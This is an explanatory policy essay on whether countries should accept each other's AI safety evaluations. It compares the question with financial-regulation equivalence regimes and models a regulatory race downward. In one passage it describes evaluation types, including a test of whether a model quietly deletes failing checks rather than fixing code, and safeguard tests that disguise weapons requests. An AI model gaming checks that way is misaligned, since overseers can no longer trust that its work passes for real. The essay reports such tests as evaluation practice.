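# Mutual recognition of AI safety evaluations between countries and the risk of a race downward

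## What it means to trust another country's AI evaluation

Under mutual recognition of AI safety evaluations, countries accept each other's tests of advanced AI models instead of repeating them. Regulators of finance, aircraft and medical devices have relied on their foreign counterparts in comparable ways for decades. Mutual recognition is attractive because one good test can serve many countries, but it could also start a race downward. If passing a test in one country opens the market in all the others, countries may lower their standards in response to each other until every country's standards are weaker than it would prefer.

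An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what dangerous things an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), the first guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, describes an evaluation as a set of tasks that testers present to a model. The testers first decide what to measure and choose relevant tasks. They then run the model on each task, often several times because its answers vary, score the answers, and report the score with a margin of error.

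A capability test measures what a model can do. Evaluators might place the model in a sealed-off copy of a company's computer network that has a known weakness, and count how often the model breaks in. A behaviour test, which specialists call a propensity evaluation, measures what a model is likely to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Evaluators might give the model a program that fails its automatic checks, ask for a repair, and see whether it fixes the fault or quietly deletes the checks. In a safeguard test, evaluators attack the developer's protections. They ask for instructions for making a nerve agent, first plainly and then disguised as an exam question or a scene in a novel, and count how many requests get a usable answer.

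These kinds of test can distort one another's results. A model that refuses to attack the practice network scores as badly as one that doesn't know how, although anyone who got past the refusal could use it for hacking. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and time to bring out what a model can do. Without it, NAAIMES warns, they risk badly misjudging the model. A low score can therefore result from a harmless model or from too little elicitation. Much of the difficulty of relying on another country's test arises because somebody who sees only the score cannot tell which.

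### Who runs the tests

The UK and the US each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The American body changed its name again in 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page now describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial systems. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) It works with developers under voluntary agreements. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI as the companies that have signed up, and counts 11 jurisdictions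 that now have an institute or something similar.

*Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, by Howell and Ifayemi, notes that the functions of the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, overlap a good deal with those of the safety institutes, but that the Office also has a wide range of other functions and powers. The institutes, by contrast, have mostly been scientific bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations when it was formed.

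Private evaluators, both companies and non-profits, do a growing share of the testing, and developers also test their own models. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside organisations to work inside their firms and assess risks there. More than 100 researchers and practitioners responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make such assessments credible. The same month, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discussed how to make the results useful once evaluators have access.

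The network of government bodies began at a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it dropped the words "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, gives the network's purpose as building a shared scientific understanding and internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. The members exchange methods and have run some tests together, but the stated purpose does not oblige them to accept each other's findings.

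The network's members also make up only part of the market for AI. China is not a member, and neither is India, which has a testing institute. The members don't all want the same thing from the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) includes among the American aims practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. NIST also promises to keep advocating for US interests in the network's discussions. This is ordinary diplomacy, but it matters to a country considering whether to rely on American tests.

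### A model from country A

Suppose that a developer in country A finishes a new model. A's national institute tests it for three weeks. The model breaks into 9 of 20 practice networks. Given 50 faulty programs to repair, it deletes the checks once. Of 200 disguised requests for help with weapons, 3 get a usable answer. A's government raises no objection, and the developer releases the model at home. It now wants to release the same model in country B, and it asks B's government not to test it a second time. (The figures are invented; later sections return to the case.)

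Country A is the home country, whose authority tests or supervises the firm or model first. Country B is the host country, where people will also use the model and whose government must decide whether to rely on A. Recognition is B's decision to accept a foreign test, tester or set of rules in place of its own. If A does the same for B, the recognition is mutual.

B has good reasons to say yes. Running the same tasks on the same model again would take money and computing power, and would probably give much the same results. A second run could reveal a faulty set-up, which can make a model perform worse without anyone noticing. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare their results with other published scores for that reason, but an occasional spot check would be enough to catch such faults.

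Expert staff are harder to find than money. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes government staff with credible expertise in AI safety as a small but growing community, with many international initiatives competing for their time. Even the United States, home to most of the leading developers, spends little. Its centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute has published advice on what evaluators should prioritise when time, computing power, access and expertise are limited. If France has to plan for these shortages, they are worse for a country with three officials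 working on the subject. A country with no institute has no test of its own, so if it rejects A's test it may have to go without one.

Repeating evaluations in each country can also cause delay. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary American scheme under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them. If all ten members of the network wanted a month each, in turn, the last would finish about 300 days after the first began. They could test at the same time, but then ten teams would need the model and the developer's help at once. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* adds that when the evaluations behind different national rules vary little, firms can work across borders more cheaply and new firms can enter the market more easily. This supports common tests more than recognition, but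 the two are linked, because country B can hardly use country A's test if it measured something other than what B needs to know.

A's institute may well have tested for dangers other than the ones that most concern B. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the American scheme's tests measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. If B mainly wants to know whether the safeguards hold when people write in B's own language, a hacking score doesn't help, however careful the testing. Languages, norms and uses differ between countries, so a model that A's institute tested in one language for one set of dangers is in a sense only partly tested for B.

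Secrecy is another problem. The American order provides for classified benchmarks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). When the government completed the tests in August 2026, the White House did not immediately disclose which metrics it would use or how it would report the results. A month later the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November the administration declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

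Some of this secrecy is sensible. Publishing test questions about biological weapons helps people who want to make such weapons, and it spoils the test because developers may train later models on the answers. Canada's institute has proposed a compromise it calls selective disclosure. Evaluators would state what a test was for and how they ran it, and withhold only the dangerous material. B could then at least judge whether A had tested properly, which it cannot do when the benchmark is classified and the metrics are unpublished.

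B may also fear that A's testers are lenient, because the developer employs people and pays taxes in A, while part of any harm would fall on B. Events in Washington have strengthened this fear. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials of the American centre would move to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and nobody has shown that a finding has changed. The centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems perform, which are the ones B would need. The same story says the centre is ceasing to publish its research, which is slightly too strong, since NIST lists a new draft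 of the centre's guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, open for comment until February 2027.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for the classified tests and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider with the technical knowledge can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors, since they do not depend on developers' money. That might well improve the tests, but a foreign government would still have to take the results on trust.

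### What B can recognise

B could accept a single test result, taking the figure of 9 networks out of 20 as true of this model without measuring it again. This is the narrowest form of trust, and B can base it on the report alone if the report gives the exact model version, the settings and the amount of elicitation. The drawback is that B has to read a new report each time the developer releases a new version.

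Or B could recognise the tester. It would then accept whatever A's institute, or some private firm, reports about any model, and would assess the organisation's skill, funding and freedom to publish instead of each individual test. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum offers some criteria: no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, no payment should depend on the findings, and the evaluator should keep full control over what it writes. The signatories had private organisations in mind, but most of the criteria also apply to a government institute if a minister is substituted for the company. Recognising a tester saves B a great deal of reading, but B may be slow to notice when a good institute loses its staff or its independence.

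The widest choice is to recognise A's whole system of rules and supervision. Besides the test itself, that system covers which models need testing, what follows from a bad result, who monitors the model after release, and whether anyone can order the developer to withdraw it. Financial regulators have several legal forms for this kind of reliance. B has to do much more under this option, because it must judge how A's officials behave in practice. Howell and Ifayemi distinguish aligning rules from aligning what institutions do, and they treat mutual recognition as a case of aligning what institutions do. The distinction is useful because two countries can have nearly identical rules that only one of them enforces. They also warn against agreeing on a lowest common denominator. They were writing about the documents that developers must supply with their models, but the warning applies at least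 as much to testing.

With AI, there is sometimes not much of a regulatory system to recognise. American testing is voluntary. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and ABC News reported that by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. A host country might reasonably respect the American centre's scientists and accept their measurements, but still find few binding duties in American rules that could replace its own.

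### The result and the release decision

A test result is evidence, but the decision to release a model also depends on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, for what benefit and with what precautions. NAAIMES expressly leaves the interpretation of results out of its guidance, so even evaluators who follow the same methods exactly have no common view of what a given score should lead to. France's institute advises evaluators to start by asking what decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. This is good advice, but it complicates recognition because a test that country A designed for its own decision may suit country B's poorly.

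A's government may find the figure of 9 networks out of 20 tolerable because the country's large firms repair their software quickly and the developer has promised to watch for suspicious accounts. B's hospitals, however, run on systems that nobody has updated for years. B can recognise A's result, believing every number in the report, and still make its own decision to postpone the release or limit the model to customers it has vetted.

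Conversely, B could follow A's decision without seeing the result. Secrecy makes this more likely. In the American scheme, the benchmarks and the threshold at which a model comes under the scheme are both classified, so a foreign government without access to them would learn, at most, how Washington had treated the model.

The developer's request for "no second test" in B could mean that B's officials read A's report and then decide for themselves, which takes some days of work. It could also mean that the model goes on sale in B on the day A clears it, in which case A's government has decided what risk B's public will bear.

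## How financial regulators rely on each other's rules

A Swiss broker who wants clients in London already has a Swiss licence and supervisor. Unless British law gives some relief, the broker also needs a British licence and must follow British rules, many of which demand much the same things as the Swiss ones. Governments have several ways to spare firms this duplication, but they name them loosely. In *The Magnificent Seven*, a 2024 survey of these arrangements, Foster tried to clarify the terms because it was unclear whether everybody used them in the same way. The distinctions matter for AI tests because they determine how much country B must find out about country A before accepting A's tests, and how easily B can reverse that decision later.

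### Six forms of reliance

Where a host country grants no relief from its rules, a foreign firm must follow the same rules as domestic firms, and the host country need not know the rules of the firm's home country. The European Commission, in *EU equivalence decisions in financial services policy* (2017), calls this national treatment and gives the United States as its example.

At the opposite extreme, the host country exempts some foreign firms from its rules, in the simplest case without examining the home country's rules. Australia, for instance, has let foreign firms seek business there without a licence if they deal only with professional clients. The host then relies more on those clients to look after themselves than on any foreign supervisor.

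In an equivalence decision, the host country examines the home country's rules and supervision and finds that they achieve the same results as its own. The host makes this decision alone, under its own law, and the home country usually does not have to recognise the host's rules in return, although some EU laws require comparable treatment.

Substituted compliance is narrower. A foreign firm stays under the host country's law and registered with its regulator, but it may meet particular duties by complying with comparable rules at home.

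Mutual recognition can rest on a treaty or on a less formal agreement between regulators. In 2017 the French and Hong Kong securities regulators agreed to admit certain investment funds from each other's markets through a fast, one-month procedure. The home regulator still supervises each fund. Their memorandum creates no legally binding rights.

A passport is a licence from one member of a bloc that is valid in all the others. The members usually have to harmonise first, which means adopting the same rules. Harmonisation alone does not make regulators rely on each other, since two countries with identical laws can each still insist on licensing every firm. British firms lost their EU passports at Brexit even though Britain had kept most of the EU's financial rules.

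| Form | Who decides | What the host compares | Who supervises afterwards | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | The host | Nothing, if the exemption is unconditional | The home authority, if home law covers the firm | The host |
| Equivalence decision | The host | The results of foreign rules and supervision | Mainly the home authority | The host |
| Substituted compliance | The host, often after a firm applies | Particular foreign duties with its own | Both authorities | The host |
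| Mutual recognition | Both countries | The results of each other's rules and supervision | Mainly the home authority, which must cooperate with the host | Either country, by the agreed procedure |
| Passport | The bloc makes the rules; the home authority licenses the firm | Nothing case by case | Mainly the home authority | The bloc, by changing its law; a member, by leaving |
| Harmonisation | All the participating countries | The content of the rules | Each country, on its own territory | Any country, unless a treaty binds it |

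Trade in goods has another variant, used in a British-American agreement on product testing. Laboratories in the exporting country check a product against the importing country's rules, so the importer has to trust the foreign laboratory but not the foreign rules. Foster doubts that finance could copy this, because home supervisors would have to apply the long rulebook of every country where their firms had clients.

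### An EU equivalence decision, step by step

The EU uses equivalence more systematically than most jurisdictions. The European Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019) reports more than 280 equivalence decisions for over 30 countries.

The Commission can find a country's rules equivalent only where an EU law gives it the power. By 2019, 17 laws contained about 40 provisions granting this power, each with its own criteria. Other laws have none, including those on payments and on the main type of retail investment fund. The Commission therefore never finds a country equivalent in general. By early 2017 Japan had 17 positive findings, the most of any country, and each covered one regulatory purpose.

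A foreign government may express interest in an assessment but has no right to one. If the Commission goes ahead, it sends questionnaires to the foreign authorities and holds technical talks with them, sometimes also taking advice from the EU's supervisory agencies for banking, insurance or securities markets. Early on, it considers the risks to the EU if firms made heavy use of the decision. *Third country equivalence in EU banking and financial regulation* (Deslandes, Dias and Magnus, 2019), an analysis for the European Parliament, notes that "high-impact" countries face a stronger regime and must give stronger assurances. A small market can therefore qualify with less evidence than a large one.

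The comparison typically has three parts, though not every EU law requires all of them. The foreign requirements must be legally binding, the foreign authorities must supervise firms effectively and enforce the requirements, and the requirements and supervision together must achieve the same results as their EU counterparts. The Commission compares outcomes rather than wording. Suppose one country makes brokers keep clients' money in separate accounts, while another relies on a compulsory guarantee fund. An assessor would ask whether clients in both countries get their money back, in full and on time, when a broker fails.

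If the answer is favourable, the Commission drafts a decision and generally opens it to public comment for 30 days. Representatives of the member states then vote on it in committee. Members of the European Parliament can send observers but have no formal say. The decision may cover the whole foreign system or only certain firms, products or authorities, and it may carry a time limit or conditions. When the Commission recognised the American rules for clearing houses in 2016, it required them to have specific internal rules on the collateral they collect and the financial resources they hold.

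Besides the decision, supervisors on both sides normally need a cooperation agreement so that EU officials can get data and, where necessary, inspect firms abroad. For some kinds of business, EU supervisors must also approve each foreign firm.

The Commission was rather late to start seriously monitoring countries whose rules it has deemed equivalent, and its decisions have explicitly mentioned reviews only since the end of 2014. Under changes that EU lawmakers agreed in 2019, the supervisory agencies monitor these countries and send the EU institutions a confidential report every year. The insurance agency has carried out an on-site assessment in Bermuda. A foreign authority's slowness to share information can be enough to trigger a review. The Commission may change or withdraw a decision at any time, with or without a transition period. In 2019 it repealed its decisions on credit rating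 agencies for five countries.

### Credit ratings and clearing houses

The EU doesn't always rely on the foreign supervisor alone. In two fields it keeps somebody, or something, within its own reach.

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Wang's doctoral thesis, *The role of the European Union equivalence regime in global capital markets* (2026), describes certification as one of two routes by which foreign ratings enter the EU. Certification depends on a decision that the foreign country's rules are equivalent to the EU's. An agency supervised under those rules can then have its ratings of foreign borrowers and securities accepted in the EU, unless the agency is so large that its failure would threaten financial stability.

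Under endorsement, a rating agency registered in the EU adopts as its own a credit rating produced by a foreign agency, usually a company in the same group. The EU agency must be able to show that the foreign agency works to standards at least as strict as the EU's, and it remains fully responsible for the rating. European officials would struggle to punish an analyst in New York for a mistake, but they can fine the sister company in Dublin that endorsed the rating. The EU has a similar route for financial benchmarks, such as the indices used to set interest payments. Endorsement is only available to foreign firms that have a European affiliate or partner willing to take responsibility for their work.

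A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in a trade, so that if one of them goes bankrupt the other still gets paid. Because so many trades run through it, its failure could bring down banks in several countries at once. EU law now sorts foreign clearing houses into two tiers. The EU relies mainly on the home country's authority to supervise those in Tier 1. Those in Tier 2 are, or probably will become, important to the stability of the EU's financial system. The EU's securities agency supervises them directly against EU requirements, alongside the home authority. As a last resort, if these requirements cannot contain the risk, the EU can insist that a clearing house serve EU firms only from an EU-authorised company, which in practice means moving that business into the EU.

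Britain kept the same design when it left the EU. The Treasury decides whether a foreign country's rules are equivalent, and the Bank of England then recognises the individual clearing house and assigns its tier. According to Foster, the home authority is the sole supervisor of a Tier 2 clearing house only if the Bank grants what the law calls comparable compliance, which is similar to American substituted compliance.

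The more a host country depends on a foreign firm, the less it relies on that firm's home supervisor. This is prudent, but it limits how much recognition can reduce duplicate supervision. The firms with the most customers abroad would gain most from having a single supervisor, yet they are the most likely to have two.

### Substituted compliance in the United States

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates most trading in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress extended American rules to large swap dealers, many of which do business from London, Paris or Tokyo. Because these rules overlapped with foreign ones, the CFTC let foreign dealers follow their home rules in place of certain American rules, according to Hedgeweek's *CFTC approves comparability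 determinations*. Its first determinations that foreign rules were comparable covered six jurisdictions. A later rule let dealers abroad, including foreign branches of American ones, follow foreign standards in certain cases once the CFTC had found those standards comparable, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *CFTC Approves Final Cross-Border Swaps Rule* (2020).

Goldman Sachs's Paris company, a swap dealer registered with the CFTC, asked the CFTC to find two EU laws on investment firms comparable to the American rules on how much capital a dealer must hold and which financial reports it must file. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Grants Substituted Compliance for French Nonbank Swap Dealers* explains that the CFTC compared the EU laws with its own approach to capital, which borrows from banking regulation. On 12 May 2026 the CFTC granted the request, with conditions. Its *Order Granting Conditional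 Substituted Compliance in Connection With Certain Capital and Financial Reporting Requirements* (2026) allows a dealer based in France and subject to those laws to meet the American requirements by complying with specified EU rules.

The dealer remains under American oversight. The conditions in a similar 2024 CFTC order for French and German dealers are a good guide to what oversight the CFTC keeps. According to RegAlert's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance for EU Nonbank Swap Dealer Capital* (2024), the dealers must send the CFTC monthly and annual financial reports, promptly tell it of adverse events and important changes in their home rules, and remain members of the American industry's self-regulatory body. The CFTC thus accepts the foreign rule and still sees the figures. This is safer than waiting for a foreign supervisor to pass on bad news, but it takes a lot of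 work. The 2024 order fills 39 pages of the government's official gazette, though it covers only capital and financial reports in two countries that share the same EU law.

The comparison also hasn't always looked predictable to outsiders. When the CFTC first adopted an outcome-based approach, lawyers called its cross-border rules confusing, unclear and rushed, and one of its commissioners questioned how it would reach its decisions, according to FX Markets' *CFTC cross-border rules slammed as ‘rushed’*.

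### The Berne agreement

Britain and Switzerland have gone furthest towards mutual recognition between countries outside a common bloc. Their finance ministers signed the Berne Financial Services Agreement on 21 December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 January 2026. In the treaty text, FCDO's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026), each country declares that it considers the other's rules and supervision to achieve equivalent outcomes for financial stability, market integrity and the protection of investors and consumers.

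The practical effects of the Berne Financial Services Agreement differ by sector. Britain defers to Switzerland for certain investment services, so Swiss firms can serve British clients under Swiss rules. Switzerland defers to Britain for many kinds of business insurance. Each defers to the other's general rules for clearing houses, but British regulators still assess every Swiss clearing house before it can enter the market. Firms can use the new access only to serve businesses and sophisticated or wealthy clients. They must be licensed at home for the service they offer and, as the FCA's *Berne Financial Services Agreement for UK and Swiss firms* explains, listed on a register. If a Swiss firm causes trouble in Britain, the Swiss authorities normally act first, but British authorities can also intervene.

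*The Berne Financial Services Agreement* (2023), published by the UK government, presents the UK's agreement with Switzerland as doing away with line-by-line equivalence assessments, which look for matching provisions. But it also mentions rigorous assessments of each country's system, and the two governments had been preparing the agreement since 2020.

Each country can still change its own law. It must tell the other about a relevant proposal by the start of any public consultation, and the other may ask for talks but cannot delay the change. Recognition then continues despite the new rule unless one side takes the steps to withdraw it. Under the EU's system, by contrast, the foreign country must keep meeting the criteria, and the Commission can act as soon as it concludes that the country no longer does.

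Withdrawing recognition under the Berne agreement takes months. Suppose Britain lost confidence in Swiss supervision of investment services and gave notice on 1 March, with its reasons. The two governments would have to start consultations immediately and do their best to save the recognition, perhaps by adding conditions. Unless those talks ended sooner, Britain could not issue its final notice until the end of May. Recognition would then last at least another 90 days, to the end of August, and firms would get time after that for an orderly wind-down of existing business. Ending the whole treaty takes 12 months' notice.

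In an emergency, either country may take measures to protect investors or the financial system without first consulting the other, if the treaty's normal procedures cannot deal with the danger. It must report the measures as soon as it reasonably can and lift them as soon as possible once it considers them unnecessary. The two countries can take disagreements about what the treaty requires to a panel of three experts, but the panel's findings are not binding and it may not examine supervisors' decisions. The agreement can therefore delay a government that wants to leave, but cannot really stop it.

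Foster sees this as the main advantage of a treaty. A country can undo a one-sided decision on its own, but a treaty partner has promised to act in good faith and follow a procedure, which suits services that run for years. But the same delay also protects a partner whose standards have slipped. Few countries may be able to copy the model. Foster cites the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier, whose study of such agreements concluded that they will probably work only between countries with similarly developed markets, similar aims and similar regulatory capacity. Britain and Switzerland are an unusually easy case because both are rich financial centres and they have a long record of cooperation.

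### Identical rules, unequal enforcement

Two hypothetical countries, C and D, have identical laws on swap dealers, which require each dealer to hold $20 million of capital. C's inspectors visit every dealer each year and have closed two that fell short. D has four inspectors for 300 dealers and has never closed one.

D should fail the EU's three-part test, even though its rule is fully harmonised with C's. The rule is binding, but supervision is not effective, and in practice some of D's dealers may hold much less than $20 million. A third country with a quite different law but diligent inspectors could pass, which is why officials compare outcomes.

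In practice, D might still be judged equivalent. The European Commission's 2017 paper acknowledges that the EU's equivalence provisions do not always require supervision to be examined as closely as the rules. Where an EU law focuses mainly on the rules, D has a very good case.

In a bloc with a passport, D's dealers would have access from the start, because the common rulebook grants it and no other member gets to assess D's inspectors first. Substituted compliance gives the host more protection. A regulator like the CFTC receives the dealer's monthly accounts and could notice the missing capital itself, provided the accounts were honest. A partner under a treaty like the Berne agreement could have refused to sign. If D's inspectorate deteriorated only after the signature, the partner would depend on what D's authorities told it, and withdrawing would be slow.

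Enforcement is also harder to observe than law. Anybody can read a statute, but D's record of no closures could mean either that D doesn't enforce its law or that all 300 dealers obey it. To tell which, an assessor needs staffing figures, inspection files and preferably a visit. Country B has the same trouble interpreting a low score on an AI capability test.

### A technical finding or a political choice

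The European Commission says that equivalence is primarily about managing risk and that every decision rests on a rigorous, case-by-case assessment. It also says that the decision is "unilateral and discretionary", and that a country that shows it meets every criterion still has no right to a positive answer. Besides the criteria, the Commission considers sanctions policy, money laundering, tax cooperation, other foreign-policy priorities, and how the other country treats EU firms. It argues that these factors indicate how much risk a country poses to the EU's financial system. This is plausible for money laundering, but less so for some of the others.

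Wang argues that equivalence is a form of conditional reliance, not merely a technical way of granting market access. In Wang's account, it serves both financial stability and the EU's influence over other countries' rules, and the balance between the two varies by partner. The EU has used equivalence to draw Switzerland and some smaller markets closer, to bargain with the United States, and to defend itself against a rival, Britain.

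The British case is the most telling because Britain had applied the EU's own rules until it left. If equivalence depended only on comparing rules, Britain should have received it nearly everywhere at first. According to Wang, the EU refused equivalence for share trading, where it depended little on London, but granted conditional recognition to clearing houses, where it depended heavily on London. The Commission can fairly reply that equivalence also depends on what a country will do next, and that Britain had left partly to write its own rules. A large neighbouring market also poses a greater risk. But caution about risk would seem to call for more hesitation over clearing, which is more dangerous, than over share trading. The EU's dependence on London explains the pattern more easily.

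International law does little to restrain this discretion. World trade rules forbid countries from using recognition to discriminate between trading partners, but Foster finds it uncertain whether the rules cover unilateral decisions made under domestic law. A government challenging a refusal would face a considerable hurdle, because the host could answer that it did not trust the relationship to work.

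The assessment and the decision are probably best understood as separate steps. Officials can establish fairly objectively that a country falls short of the criteria, and that normally rules out a positive decision. When a country meets the criteria, the decision can still depend on politics. A government that raises its standards to win recognition may therefore not get it, and an EU refusal does not prove that the other country's rules are poor.

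## When recognition causes a race downward, and when it does not

Before country B recognises country A's tests, passing a lenient test in A gives a developer access only to A's market. Afterwards it gives access to B's as well, and A may be tempted to attract developers by asking less of them. If B responds by relaxing its own tests, a race downward has begun. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), fears such a race in AI and proposes mutual recognition of core safety standards as part of the remedy. That may be right if "core" means an agreed minimum, but recognition without one can start the race that Marwala wants to prevent.

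### Arbitrage, taste and useful competition

A developer engages in regulatory arbitrage if it moves its testing from country B to country A because A's testers ask fewer questions. This can happen without either government changing its rules, but a race requires governments to react. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) count regulatory competition as a race only if firms move across borders in response to differences in regulation and governments shape their rules to influence those moves. They survey labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules and conclude that the two conditions rarely hold together.

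Countries may also have different standards because some tolerate more risk than others. If A tolerates more risk than B, developers who dislike B's caution may gather in A. This isn't a problem, at least while B still decides for itself what to admit. A's standard reflects its own tolerance for risk if A would keep the same standard even when no developer could move.

Some competition is good. If A's institute cuts its test from 30 days to 10 by automating the scoring, and still finds everything it found before, B should copy it. But A could also cut the test to 10 days by putting less effort into elicitation, and a foreign official would see much the same result either way, a shorter test and a satisfied developer.

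Whether a fall in standards counts as a "race" depends partly on the definition. Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2024), in *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, reserve "race to the bottom" for cases where at least one regulator offers banks the rules that maximise their profits. This never happens in their model, because regulators care about the cost of bank failures and so keep rules stricter than banks want. Regulators may still set weaker rules than they would if no bank could move, which the paper calls competitive deregulation. That is bad enough to count as a race downward, because competition has pushed rules below the level regulators want.

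A race downward can happen without any country visibly lowering a standard. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) discusses a "political drag effect", in which governments hold back from stricter rules that their citizens want because they fear losing business, even where the fear is unfounded. Few countries have binding rules on AI testing that they could relax, so a race in this field might consist largely of governments not raising their standards.

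### Ten developers and two countries

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten developers each need one test, and that countries A and B recognise each other's tests unconditionally. A country gains 1 from each test it hosts, in fees, skilled jobs and a close relationship with the developer. A strict test catches the dangerous models, but a lenient one misses some. Each leniently tested model therefore causes 0.3 in expected harm to each country, wherever it was tested, because people in both countries use it. Developers prefer lenient tests, and they split evenly between the two countries when the standards are the same.

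If both countries test strictly, each hosts five tests and gets 5. If only A turns lenient, all ten developers go there. A earns 10 but loses 3 from the harm their models cause, which leaves it with 7. B hosts no tests and suffers the same harm, so it gets −3. If B turns lenient as well, the developers divide evenly again and each country gets 5 − 3 = 2.

| | B tests strictly | B tests leniently |
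|---|---|---|
| **A tests strictly** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −3, B gets 7 |
| **A tests leniently** | A gets 7, B gets −3 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by being lenient whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B is strict, and 2 instead of −3 if B is lenient. The same is true of B, so both end up lenient and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 5 they would get if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen without either government being reckless or corrupt. If only A is lenient, it gets the whole benefit of hosting ten tests but bears only half of the harm. If it had to bear all of the harm, leniency would bring it 10 − 6 = 4 instead of 5, and it would stay strict.

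Hosts are no longer tempted to be lenient when each tests for itself. A developer that wants customers in B then has to pass B's test, however easy A's was. Leniency wins A no additional business, and it still causes A 3 in harm from the ten models at home. The drawback is that the developers now need twenty tests instead of ten.

The dilemma also depends on how many developers would move and how much harm lenient tests cause. If only four of the ten developers were willing to change countries, a lenient A would host seven tests and get 7 − 2.1 = 4.9, slightly less than it gets by staying strict. If instead the harm were 0.6 per model, turning lenient against a strict partner would bring only 4. But a country that expects its partner to be lenient would still do better to be lenient too, getting −1 instead of −6. Two countries could thus get stuck with lenient tests that neither would have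 introduced alone, because each expected the other to be lenient.

### The threat of withdrawal

B can threaten to stop recognising A's tests if A becomes lenient. Suppose B needs k periods to detect the leniency, and A then gets only 2 in every period from then on, the same as if B had become lenient too. Let d be the weight A gives to the next period relative to the present one, so that at d = 0.9 a gain in the next period counts for nine-tenths of the same gain now.

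If A stays strict, it gets 5 in every period, for a total of 5/(1 − d). If it turns lenient, it gets 7 for the k periods before B notices and 2 in each period after that, for a total of (7 − 5d^k)/(1 − d). A therefore does at least as well by staying strict when d^k is at least 0.4. This requires a d of at least 0.40 if B notices after one period, and at least about 0.80 if B takes four.

Neither figure looks very demanding for a government that expects to be in office for the consequences. If a period is a year and A's government discounts the future by 5% annually, the threat would still work even if B took 17 years to notice. But a minister who sees a one-in-four chance of leaving office each year, and who doesn't care what happens afterwards, has a d of at most 0.75, so a four-year delay would be too long for the threat to work.

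Legal procedure lengthens the delay k. Under the Berne agreement, withdrawal normally takes about six months, and a lenient partner could keep its extra business during that time. The threat of withdrawal is also weaker if withdrawal would do A less harm. If it left A with 4 a period instead of 2, d^k would have to be at least two-thirds, so with a delay of four periods, d would have to be at least about 0.90. If A could do as well without recognition as with it, the threat would not deter it at all.

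The calculation also depends on B eventually finding out. That is optimistic for AI tests, because B may not be able to tell from a low score that elicitation was poor.

### Harm that crosses borders anyway

B must also be willing to carry out its threat. Some of the harm from A's models reaches B even if B refuses them, since a criminal in A can use one to attack a hospital in B. Suppose this accounts for 0.2 of the 0.3 in harm that each leniently tested model does to B. Refusing ten such models then saves B only 1, rather than 3, and B's firms and public lose the use of them. If the ten models are worth more than 1 to B, it does better to keep admitting them. A can work this out too, so the threat does little to deter it.

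Testing every model again also protects B only partly. B's own strict test can prevent the 0.1 of harm that comes from use in B, but not the 0.2 that comes from abroad. Retesting does remove A's commercial reason to be lenient, so there may be fewer dangerous models. But if A is lenient for another reason, such as haste or lack of staff, B can reduce the harm from abroad only by influencing how A tests. A minimum standard that every participating country must keep, called a floor, would give B some of that influence.

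### Goods that pollute

Costinot (2008), in *A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards*, models a similar problem for goods that pollute where they are used. Two countries each have one firm that sells in both countries, and a clean version of the product costs more to make. Under mutual recognition, each government decides whether its own firm must make the clean version for both markets. Under national treatment, each government sets one standard for everything sold in its territory.

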